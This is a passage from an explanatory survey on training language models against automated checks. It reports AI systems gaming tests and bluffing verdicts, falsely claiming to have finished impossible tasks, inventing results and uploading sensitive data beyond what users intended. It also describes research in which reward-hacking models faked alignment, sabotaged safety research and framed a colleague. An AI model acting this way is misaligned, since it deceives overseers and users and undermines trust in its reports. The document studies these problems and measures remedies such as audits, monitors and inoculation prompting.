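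Setting *b* to zero would remove the reward for bluffing, but the model would then earn nothing for recognising a correct program. Where possible, it is better to require evidence for both verdicts. For example, a verdict of "correct" could require a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification.

### Testing the threshold in seven conditions

Most of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments used Datalog, a simple logical language. The model had to decide whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. A program can check evidence for either answer, but the researchers still gave a reward of *b* for unproved claims that the goal follows, to imitate the verdict "correct". When they rewarded only answers with valid evidence, the models stayed at least 90% honest throughout training.

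They also trained two models on short Python functions, half of which they had broken by making a single change to each. Another model solved school mathematics problems and could answer "I don't know" for a guaranteed reward. In that case, bluffing means the model claims not to know an answer it could have found.

The researchers measured *p* before training. A run "survived" if the model finally gave the honest answer on at least 60% of the items where a bluff was possible, and "collapsed" if it did so on 20% or fewer. The table gives the closest values of *pr*/*b* at which all runs collapsed or all survived. "Pretrained on evidence" means the model had first trained with a reward only for answers with valid evidence, which raised its *p*.

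| Task and model | *p* | All runs collapsed at | All runs survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, shorter proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, shorter proofs, pretrained on evidence | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, longer proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, longer proofs, pretrained on evidence | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen model | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi model | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
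| Mathematics with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended in collapse, which is a good result for a prediction with no fitted constants. But many entries come from a single run, and the code results leave a wide gap. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and trained for no more than 200 steps.

At a ratio of 1.25, the code models' honesty first fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. Half the programs in training were correct, so the models were often rewarded for truthfully saying "correct", and they began to say it about buggy programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation by training one model only on buggy programs. After 10 steps it recognised 92% of buggy programs, compared with 26% with the usual mixture. After 30 steps, however, it called none of the correct programs correct, down from 80% before training.

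### Random payments and excessive rewards

Honesty survived in some runs slightly below the threshold because the model got better at finding valid evidence, which raised *p*. Honesty recovers if *p* rises far enough before the model stops making honest attempts, which is the race the title refers to.

A control experiment replaced the checker with a lottery that gave a reward of *r* for an honest verdict with a probability equal to the starting value of *p*. Both schemes gave the same average reward at first, but only the checker rewarded improvement. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived and two more avoided collapse, while all nine with the lottery collapsed. On Datalog with shorter proofs, at a ratio of 0.95, honesty in the four runs with the checker fell to lows of between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%.

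Raising *r* much further causes the opposite error, in which the models call correct programs buggy. The researchers predicted that the code models would start doing this once *pr*/*b* exceeded about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, the models still called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, about as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, those shares fell to 45% and 52%, even though the models recognised most of the buggy programs. A developer who measured honesty only on buggy programs would see an improvement and miss this error.

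The race suggests a training schedule that Bottman and Oblomkov call "generous, then cut". The developer first rewards checked evidence generously so that the model improves, then reduces the reward once the model succeeds often enough that honesty is the better strategy at the lower reward. On the longer Datalog proofs, the first stage raised *p* from 66% to 77%. With *r* then set to 1.39 times *b*, the model stayed at least 67% honest in three runs and ended at 78% to 82%. Models trained at that reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and ended at 20% to 47%. All three successful runs started from the same improved model, so they are weaker evidence than three independent repetitions would be.

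Before training, the researchers had fitted a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether an answer is true. They applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed on the shorter Datalog proofs. Given one goal that followed from the facts and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The models still represented the distinction internally but had stopped reporting it.

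The probe would still need a new cut-off to work as a lie detector. Training had shifted its scores, so at the original cut-off it classified 55% to 98% of the goals that didn't follow as though they did, which is also how the models now answered. To find a new cut-off, a developer would need some examples with known answers. Measuring *p* also requires programs known to be buggy, though a developer can make these by breaking working programs.

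### Consistency as a substitute for truth

Where no stored answer, test or later event is available, a program can still check whether a model's claims fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic published in June 2025, used this idea to train models without any human labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with a pretrained model and a set of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems. It then searches for a good set of true-or-false labels:

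1. The program gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model considers most likely, given the claims already labelled.
3. It looks for contradictions and changes labels to resolve them. For example, two solutions to one problem can't both be right if their final answers differ.
4. It keeps the changes if they improve the overall score. It sometimes keeps changes that lower the score, but does so less often as the search continues, which helps it escape from a poor start.
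5. When the search is finished, the developer trains the model on the labels.

The overall score rises when the model can predict each label from all the others, and falls with each contradiction. Without the penalty for contradictions, giving every claim the same label would score well, because the model could easily predict each one. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty in a test on comparisons between chatbot responses, the search almost always ended with the same label on every claim.

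Training on these labels worked about as well as training on the correct labels for judging mathematical solutions and recognising common misconceptions. For judging which chatbot response was more helpful and harmless, it worked better than training on human labels. In another test, models had to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, as did training on correct labels, while people reached 60%.

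Wen and colleagues then used the method to train a reward model for a chatbot. That model scored 75.0% on a benchmark for reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels. The resulting chatbot won 60% of comparisons against the human-supervised version. Another Anthropic reward model judged those comparisons, so they don't directly show what people would prefer. Both chatbots were far behind the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for longer and on more data.

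The researchers also looked for ways to make ICM fail. Starting with eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately. But when they defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, without telling the model, ICM did no better than guessing. ICM can bring out only concepts that the model already associates with the task. It also can't handle long inputs, because many examples have to fit into the model's context at once.

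### Why a coherent falsehood passes

True statements can't contradict one another, so a contradiction shows that at least one claim is false. But claims that are consistent with one another can still be false. Suppose a model overstates every distance between towns by 10%. The length of each journey still equals the sum of its stages, and the longest road is still the longest. Comparing the distances with one another wouldn't reveal the error, but measuring a single road would.

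Wen and colleagues acknowledge an earlier objection that features other than truth can also satisfy consistency rules. For example, a model could label claims by whether most people believe them. The researchers expect mutual predictability to help, since the labels must also follow a concept that is natural to the model. But popular belief may be such a concept too, and a model that has absorbed a common misconception may predict the false labels very confidently.

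One of their own experiments points to this risk. The model learned better from ICM's labels than from equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding. If so, the remaining errors are probably systematic, and searching further for consistency would tend to preserve them.

ICM still depends on labels, but the model produces them. It labels each claim as true or false, or picks the better of two responses, and training then treats those labels as correct. People don't have to label each example, but they still supply the claims, the task description and the consistency rules. Wen and colleagues would also have people check that the model has interpreted a principle as intended.

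### Disagreement as a warning

A second model can reveal some errors that the first model's consistency check would miss. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have one model answer a question and then measure how unlikely the answer is under a second model. They take the geometric mean of the probabilities the second model gives to the answer's tokens, then divide 1 by the result to get a surprise score. If the probabilities for a two-token answer are 0.5 and 0.02, their geometric mean is 0.1 and the surprise score is 10. A high score suggests an error, even if the first model was highly confident.

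On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a wrong answer had a higher surprise score than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for a score based on the first model's own uncertainty. Models of similar size from different companies worked as well as a stronger model checking a weaker one, probably because they make different mistakes. On school mathematics, the surprise score's advantage was smaller, at 62% to 58%. Having the second model solve the problem itself and comparing the two answers raised the 62% to about 90%, but took much more computing.

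The signal fails when the models share their errors. For one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy on trivia questions, it scored 42%, worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 85%. Many language models learn from similar text, so agreement between them may only mean that they learned the same mistake.

Gorbett and Jana suggest using disagreement to choose which answers to check more closely, and they tested it only on answers from models they hadn't trained against it. Rewarding low disagreement in training would favour answers to which the second model assigns high probability. The first model could then get a higher reward for repeating a popular misconception than for giving a correct but unfamiliar answer.

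## What happens when training exploits an imperfect check?

Ordinary tests can also reinforce errors, as agreement between models can. A faulty test does more damage when more of the answers that pass it are wrong, which depends partly on the test and partly on how good the model already is at the task.

### Harder tasks make the same check worse

Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 2% of incorrect ones. If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts, then in 1,000 attempts it writes 100 correct programs and 900 incorrect ones. The suite accepts all 100 correct programs and about 18 incorrect ones, so about 15% of the rewarded programs are wrong. On problems that the model solves only 0.1% of the time, about 95% of the rewarded programs are wrong.

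| Attempts that are correct | Correct programs accepted, per 1,000 attempts | Wrong programs accepted | Share of rewarded programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 10% | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 20 | 95% |

The suite is equally strict in every row. To keep wrong programs at 15% of the programs it accepts on the hardest problems, it could accept only about one wrong program in 5,500. A check has to become about a hundred times stricter to hold that share steady when correct answers become a hundred times rarer.

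GRPO makes this worse because it rewards rare successes most strongly, and on the hardest problems, a program that is the only one to pass is usually wrong. If six of eight attempts pass the test suite, each of the six has an advantage of +0.25, compared with +0.875 for a single passing attempt.

Wrong programs that pass the tests by luck may have little in common, in which case training has no consistent error to reinforce. The danger is greater when wrong programs pass by using a trick that the model can learn, such as returning the expected results without computing them. The model then uses the trick more often, and the test suite accepts far more than 2% of the model's wrong programs.

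### When reward rises and correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when this kind of training does more harm than good. Let *p* be the share of answers that the check accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the check never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*). Suppose training raises *p* from 50% to 60% and *q* from 30% to 50%. The average reward rises by 10 percentage points, but the share of correct answers falls from 35% to 30%.

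At any moment in training, correctness falls while reward rises if

*p* × (growth rate of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (growth rate of *p*).

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted answers is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the check accepts more answers.

Whether *q* grows depends on two effects. The first, which Moya and colleagues call *hack bias*, is that wrong answers influence each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so training favours them more strongly as they become more common. The second, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is how learning from correct answers changes the model's tendency to cheat. For example, learning to study the tests closely might help a model write better programs but improve its ability to fake a pass even more. Learning from correct answers can also reduce cheating, and this reduction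 can outweigh hack bias.

Moya and colleagues ran a simple simulation of training from different starting values of *q*. When *q* started at 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the start. These thresholds may not apply to real models, but the pattern makes the earlier calculation more worrying because *q* starts higher on harder problems.

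They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right only in those two places. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of answers on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had deliberately taught the model to copy the hint, using 30% of its earlier training examples. The experiment therefore shows that an exploit can become dominant once a model has learned it, but doesn't measure how often models discover one.

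A little exposure to cheating may be enough to teach a model to exploit a check. In the controlled coding environment of *Countdown-Code* (2026), a small amount of cheating in the training examples made otherwise robust models likely to cheat during later reinforcement learning. Some models that could do the mathematics stopped doing it because the exploit earned a high reward for less effort.

### What the training record can't show

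Moya and colleagues prove that the training record, which contains every prompt, answer and reward, isn't enough to detect the problem. Their argument compares two versions of a task, one in which every accepted answer is right and one in which half are wrong. If the check gives the same verdicts in both, the rewards and updates will follow the same pattern, and an alarm based on them will go off equally often. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also losing right ones.

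In the proof, any answer the check accepts could be right or wrong. In practice, developers know more. For example, a program that stops before the tests run hasn't solved the problem. But that knowledge comes from outside the check, and by the theorem, some such knowledge is necessary.

Moya and colleagues propose audits, in which someone labels a sample of the accepted answers. Training then discourages the wrong answers that the audits find, with a correction designed to keep the overall acceptance rate growing as before. On the digit task, 97.2% of answers were correct when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

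Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers still requires many labels. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run scored about 5.3 million answers. If a check accepted half of them, the audit would require about 660,000 judgements. At a minute each, that is more than five years of work for one person. A smaller sample might be enough, but the experiment didn't test one below a quarter.

Developers can also audit the check before training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, weakened an exact verifier in seven ways, for example by checking only the outcome, using out-of-date rules or substituting a language model as judge. They trained models against each version. An audit of the weakened verifier, together with a short pilot run, predicted which kind of hacking would follow. The exact verifier let them measure the damage in every run, which developers can't do in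 fields where no exact verifier exists.

### How often models cheat

Evaluators can measure cheating with impossible tasks, such as a coding problem whose tests contradict its instructions. An honest model reports the conflict, so a model that passes must have exploited the tests. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues cited developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. When the prompt told Opus 4.7 not to exploit the tests, its cheating rate fell to 12.5%, so clear instructions can prevent much of this behaviour.

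The 45% and 29% figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest. They also come from tasks that can't be completed honestly, and cheating is probably much rarer in ordinary use. Both companies have released newer models since.

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 found that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about one in 400 real tasks from OpenAI employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. Examples included inventing research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, so the figure covers more than cheating on checks.

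Cheating also makes a model's ability hard to measure. METR, which estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, found in June 2026 that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating. For example, suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the rest. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator leaves out the 30 tasks. In each case, the evaluator still doesn't know how many of those 30 the model could have solved honestly.

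In its August 2026 report on the attack on Hugging Face, METR concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed motivated mainly by an interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Tests that make honest work fail

Developers can also create impossible tasks by accident. If the tests reject every correct solution but accept a trick, training reinforces only the trick.

OpenAI's audits in 2026 found faulty tests in two well-known benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, and the related SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI examined 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark.

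In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's AI models, reports similar faults in training data. The team builds training tasks from changes that programmers have made to public software. It confirms that each task's tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, but this doesn't ensure that the tests match the instructions. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions, and some tests required the output to reproduce a typo.

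Tasks that the team's model never solved were much more likely to have these faults. A developer who moves on to unsolved problems for a challenge may therefore get worse tests as well as fewer successes.

The team used a language model agent to inspect the tasks and remove the faulty ones. Judged against human reviewers, the agent was good at recognising clear instructions, with a best score of 94.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. It was less good at deciding whether the tests matched the instructions, with a best score of 81.2. Training on the tasks it approved improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third. This method relies on a model's judgement only once per task, and an automatic check can still score the answers.

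### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

Reward hacking is a more serious problem if a model that cheats on coding tests also behaves badly elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). *Emergent misalignment* means that training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues had already observed this in models trained to write insecure code without telling the user.

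The Anthropic experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers started with a pretrained language model.
2. They gave it information about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers.
3. They trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training, where these tricks earned the reward.
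4. They tested its behaviour in situations that had nothing to do with the coding tasks.

The reward depended only on passing coding tests. The models learned to cheat, and their behaviour also got worse in other ways. They pretended to accept their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about harmful goals.

Three remedies helped: preventing the model from learning to cheat, giving it safety training on a wider range of situations, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated but didn't become broadly misaligned. A likely explanation is that a model normally associates cheating with bad character, so learning to cheat makes other bad behaviour more likely. A prompt that permits cheating would weaken that association.

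### Attempts to reproduce the result

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly because they don't have Anthropic's models or training tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced the design at the UK's AI Security Institute with four openly available models. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the tricks, even though it also included an instruction not to use them. When the models had only read about the tricks in synthetic documents, two learned to cheat.

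The broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. In runs that used only documents, the highest average misbehaviour rate across the evaluations was 12.8%, mostly because of one scenario. In that scenario, a model working as a trading assistant could increase its own influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. The model framed the colleague in 65% of trials, but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials in three other evaluations. In a second run, the same model framed the colleague 39% of the time. The largest model misbehaved less after training in one setting.

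The documents may also have caused some of the final misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported that reading them didn't make the model misbehave, but Golechha and colleagues found that two of their four models behaved worse after reading them, before any reinforcement learning.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main effect more clearly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and described the tricks to the model in the prompt. Misbehaviour increased in runs where the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to or where the researchers closed the loopholes. This makes it more likely that learning to cheat caused the increase. However, language models judged the misbehaviour, so the results rely on model labels.

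The effect is far from universal. When researchers trained two other large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a wider range of exploitable coding tasks without describing any tricks, both learned to cheat often but showed almost no broader misbehaviour. Perhaps they learned a collection of separate tricks instead of coming to treat themselves as cheats, but nobody has established this. Together, the experiments show that training reliably teaches models to exploit weak checks. Whether broader misbehaviour follows seems to depend on the model and how it learns about the tricks.

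### Teaching the model a different view of cheating

In Jose and Stastny's experiment, inoculation prompting kept misbehaviour close to that of models that never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit, but their models misbehaved so rarely that the test was unlikely to detect one. Inoculation prompting needs no labels, but the developer has to anticipate the bad behaviour well enough to describe it. Its main drawback is that the model goes on cheating, possibly more than before.

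Jose and Stastny tried to provide the same protection in advance. They trained the Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended that view when challenged. But its answers about cheating were a poor guide to how learning to cheat would affect it. After it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models not trained on the documents. On a combined misbehaviour score from 0 to 1, its runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

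Teaching a model that cheating is wrong didn't stop it from cheating either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model on written principles that included a rule never to game an evaluation, then rewarded it for doing so. The model still learned to cheat, and continuing to reward it for following the principles during this training didn't reduce the cheating. In a version trained without the principles, cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Automatic monitors caught a larger share of that version's cheating than of the cheating by the model trained on the principles.

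The model trained on the principles cheated less on written tasks unlike the coding exercises, so the earlier training had some effect, but it couldn't offset a reward for breaking the rule. Developers may do better to correct the reward early, since Shen's penalties worked better before a model had learned to break the rules.

### Hidden tests and monitored shortcuts

The simplest way to correct the reward is to hide some of the tests, so that the model can't copy their expected results into its program. In one set of runs that the Qwen Team studied, 30% showed signs of fitting the program to the tests the model could see. These runs passed the final check 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs. The shortcut didn't seem to help, though models may use it more on problems they would have failed anyway.

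A second, hidden test suite can greatly reduce false acceptances if its mistakes are independent of the first suite's. Suppose each suite accepts 2% of wrong programs. Only 0.04% of wrong programs will then pass both. If 0.1% of all programs are correct, the share of rewarded programs that are wrong falls from 95% to 29%. But if the same person misunderstands the task and writes both suites, the second may catch almost none of the wrong programs that the first accepts.

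Hidden tests take extra work for each task and require the same kind of judgement as the visible ones. They can also lose their value if they determine the reward, because the model learns a little from each verdict about what they accept. A developer can keep some tests out of training altogether, but those tests can only reveal a problem, not correct it.

A model can find a finished solution elsewhere even when the tests are hidden. The Qwen Team removed later changes from the software's history and blocked internet access for tasks that didn't need it. The model still retrieved material from an existing solution in 4.3% of runs, and those runs passed 72.3% of the time. The team then added a monitor that compared each run's commands, file edits and network activity with a list of suspicious patterns, and penalised runs that matched. The table shows the average results on three versions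 of SWE-bench.

| Outcome | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no shortcut flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a shortcut flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, while the rate of passes without a flagged shortcut rose by 20 points. A developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model that cheated more. The same monitor set the penalties and classified the final results, so a pass that used a shortcut it missed would count as honest.

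Matching a defined pattern takes little judgement, as with Shen's rules for workplace agents, but the patterns have to keep changing. After each period of training, a reviewer model examined recent runs for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the list. The choice of patterns therefore still depended on a model's judgement, and the monitor could penalise a shortcut only after the reviewer had noticed it.

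### Critics that look for a failing test

A second model could search for failures in each answer during training. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a generator and a critic together. The generator writes an answer, and the critic proposes one specific way it may be wrong, such as a false date or an input on which a program fails. A separate validator checks that point. The critic earns the reward if the validator confirms the failure, and the generator earns it otherwise.

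An answer that must meet many requirements fails if it breaks any one of them, so a critic needs to find only one failure. The validator has to confirm that failure, so the critic can't earn a reward just by sounding persuasive, as a debater facing a weak judge might.

Wu and colleagues tested this on eight-sentence biographies. Checking every claim in the training answers took about 439,000 calls to the validator and raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 86.7%. The critic method reached 88.9% with about 77,000 calls. A reward model, which needed no calls, reached only 72.3%. On programming tasks, the critic method had the highest average score of the methods compared, using 9% of the training data. A critic that kept learning worked better than a fixed one.

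How well the method works depends on how often the critic finds a failure when one exists. Suppose the original test suite accepts 2% of wrong programs and a critic finds a failing test for 90% of those. The false acceptance rate falls to 0.2%. If the generator solves 1% of problems, the share of rewarded programs that are wrong falls from 66% to 17%. If it solves only 0.1%, the share is 67% even with the critic, because the tenfold drop in the success rate cancels the tenfold improvement in the check.

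Developers also have to pay to train and run a second model, although fewer calls to the validator can offset some of that cost. The amount of human or model judgement that comes back into the process depends on the validator. For biographies, the validator compared claims with Wikipedia, so it relied on what people had already written. For a program, running the test is automatic, but without a reference solution or a general rule for correct outputs, a person or model has to decide whether the failure is real.

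### Checks that improve along with the model

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward will keep working as models improve, so developers have to keep improving their checks. The Qwen Team wants a check to be practical at the scale of training, to reflect what the user wants, and to remain reliable when training pushes a model to exploit it. The paper argues that existing methods usually meet only two of these three requirements. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what users want. Language model judges cover more, but capable models can learn to fool them. Expert reviewers judge well, but they can't review millions of answers.

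In the team's work on web pages, a judge that saw only the code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the model learned to write longer and longer code. The team replaced this judge with a system that opened each page in a browser, clicked buttons and filled in forms before another model scored the result. Training against the new system produced better pages without the growth in length. The final score was still a model's label, but it now drew on evidence of whether the page worked.

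Users can also provide the judgement. The team collected more than half a million exchanges between software engineers and a coding assistant, and had a language model classify each reply as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, because people usually moved on to the next request when the work was good. These judgements took little extra effort to collect because the engineers were already using the assistant. But users can judge only what they notice, so training on their replies could still reward work with hidden faults.

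Not every fixed check will eventually fail. A complete specification for a sorting function doesn't become less accurate when a better model writes the function, and a sound proof checker will still reject an invalid proof. Eventual failure is more plausible for web pages, large software projects and other work where nobody has written down everything the user wants. For that work, developers have to keep collecting new judgements as long as training continues, and each new version of the check can have faults of its own.

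## Does good behaviour learned on checkable tasks carry over?

Collecting new judgements throughout training is expensive, and for some safety questions nobody can supply reliable ones. Developers could instead train a model on tasks that have good checks, in the hope that training which raises its scores on those tasks also improves its behaviour on uncheckable ones enough that nobody has to label it there.

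This hope covers three kinds of transfer:

- *from easy to hard*: a model that learns from problems people can mark also does better on harder problems of the same sort
- *from checkable to open-ended*: a model that learns from questions with right answers also does better on requests that have none, such as requests for advice
- *from skill to conduct*: a model that learns to solve problems also refuses harmful requests, respects limits and tells the truth

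Evidence for one kind of carry-over is only weak evidence for the others. A chess player who practises against weak opponents may do better against strong ones without becoming a better writer or a more honest person.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, studied the first kind with competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to 5. They used worked solutions only for levels 1 to 3. They trained an evaluator, a model that scores solutions, on these levels, then used it to choose or reward solutions to the harder problems.

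A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of a test covering all five levels when it used an evaluator to choose among 1,024 attempts at each problem. In reinforcement learning, an evaluator trained on the easy problems could lead to better results than checking final answers at every level.

This method still needed humans to supervise the easy problems. Level 5 problems also have the same form as level 3 problems, and the researchers could measure the transfer only because they had the answers to both.

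### From checkable questions to conversation

RLVR and RLHF usually differ in two ways at once, the prompts a model practises on and the source of the reward. A comparison of a model trained by RLVR on mathematics with one trained by RLHF on conversation therefore can't show which difference matters. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the two. (They are not the team that proposed complementary labels.)

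Their main experiments started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters. Every run used the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts, which came from competition mathematics, questions on many subjects, chat requests, or a mixture. The reward came from one of three sources:

- a rule that compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored answer
- a small language model that made the same comparison for questions on many subjects
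- a reward model trained on human preferences, which could score a response to any prompt and never saw a stored answer

Two of the runs used the same mathematics problems in the same order and differed only in the reward. The table gives scores in per cent. MATH500 tests mathematics and HumanEval tests programming. The last two columns show how often a judge model preferred the trained model's response over that of a fixed comparison model.

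| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Rule | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Answer comparison by a model | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
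| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of prompts and reward made little difference to performance in mathematics and programming. Training on chat requests helped about as much as training on mathematics, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already capture some of what makes an answer correct. On the hardest competition problems, the model trained with the rule did slightly better, solving 14.3% compared with 11.7% for the chat-trained model.

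Performance in conversation depended on both the reward and the training questions. Replacing the rule with the reward model on the same mathematics problems added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, probably because a mathematics problem leaves little room for one correct response to be better than another. On questions from many subjects, the same change added 12.7 points. Training on more checkable questions didn't produce the same gains. An earlier model trained on 46 times as many scored 30.3, about the same as the run on 5,000 mathematics problems.

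Training on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to 29.9, but some of that increase probably came from the model learning to finish its answers rather than from transfer. Before training, 25.6% of its Arena-Hard responses ran to the length limit, compared with 3.2% afterwards. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that could already follow instructions, training on mathematics with the rule raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while training on chat requests with the reward model raised it to 35.1.

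The same asymmetry appeared with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. A second judge gave lower scores (21.9 for the chat run and 8.9 for mathematics with the rule) and a smaller gap between them, but ranked the runs in the same order. The comparison favours the reward model, because it learned to predict people's preferences and the conversation benchmarks also measure preference. The experiment also could not test chat requests with a rule, because the requests had no stored answers.

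Training on human preferences improved checkable work almost as much as training on checks did, but training on checks improved open-ended work much less than training on preferences did. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to do without labels. The researchers also didn't test the third kind of transfer. Their benchmarks measure the quality of conversation, and they gave their models no safety training.

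Developers can also train directly on open-ended tasks instead of relying on transfer alone. When Yin and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with the rule and then on chat with the reward model, it reached 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, both higher than either stage achieved alone. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) train a shared network for both kinds of goal at once, with a separate output layer for each goal. Both approaches still use labels for the open-ended part.

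### What RLVR does to existing safety behaviour

The third kind of transfer matters most for alignment. Most studies of it test only whether a model that already refuses harmful requests still refuses them after training on mathematics or code. Earlier research had found that further training often weakens refusals, even when the training data is harmless.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared eight Qwen2.5 models, each with 7 or 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. Six were trained by RLVR and two by supervised fine-tuning, in which they learned to imitate worked examples of reasoning. The tests used 1,418 prompts in five sets, covering hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and harmful requests in general, and a classifier judged whether each response was harmful.

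On average, the rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by about 25 points after supervised fine-tuning. The results for individual models are less reassuring. The table shows the rates on the largest set, which has 1,000 prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
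| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

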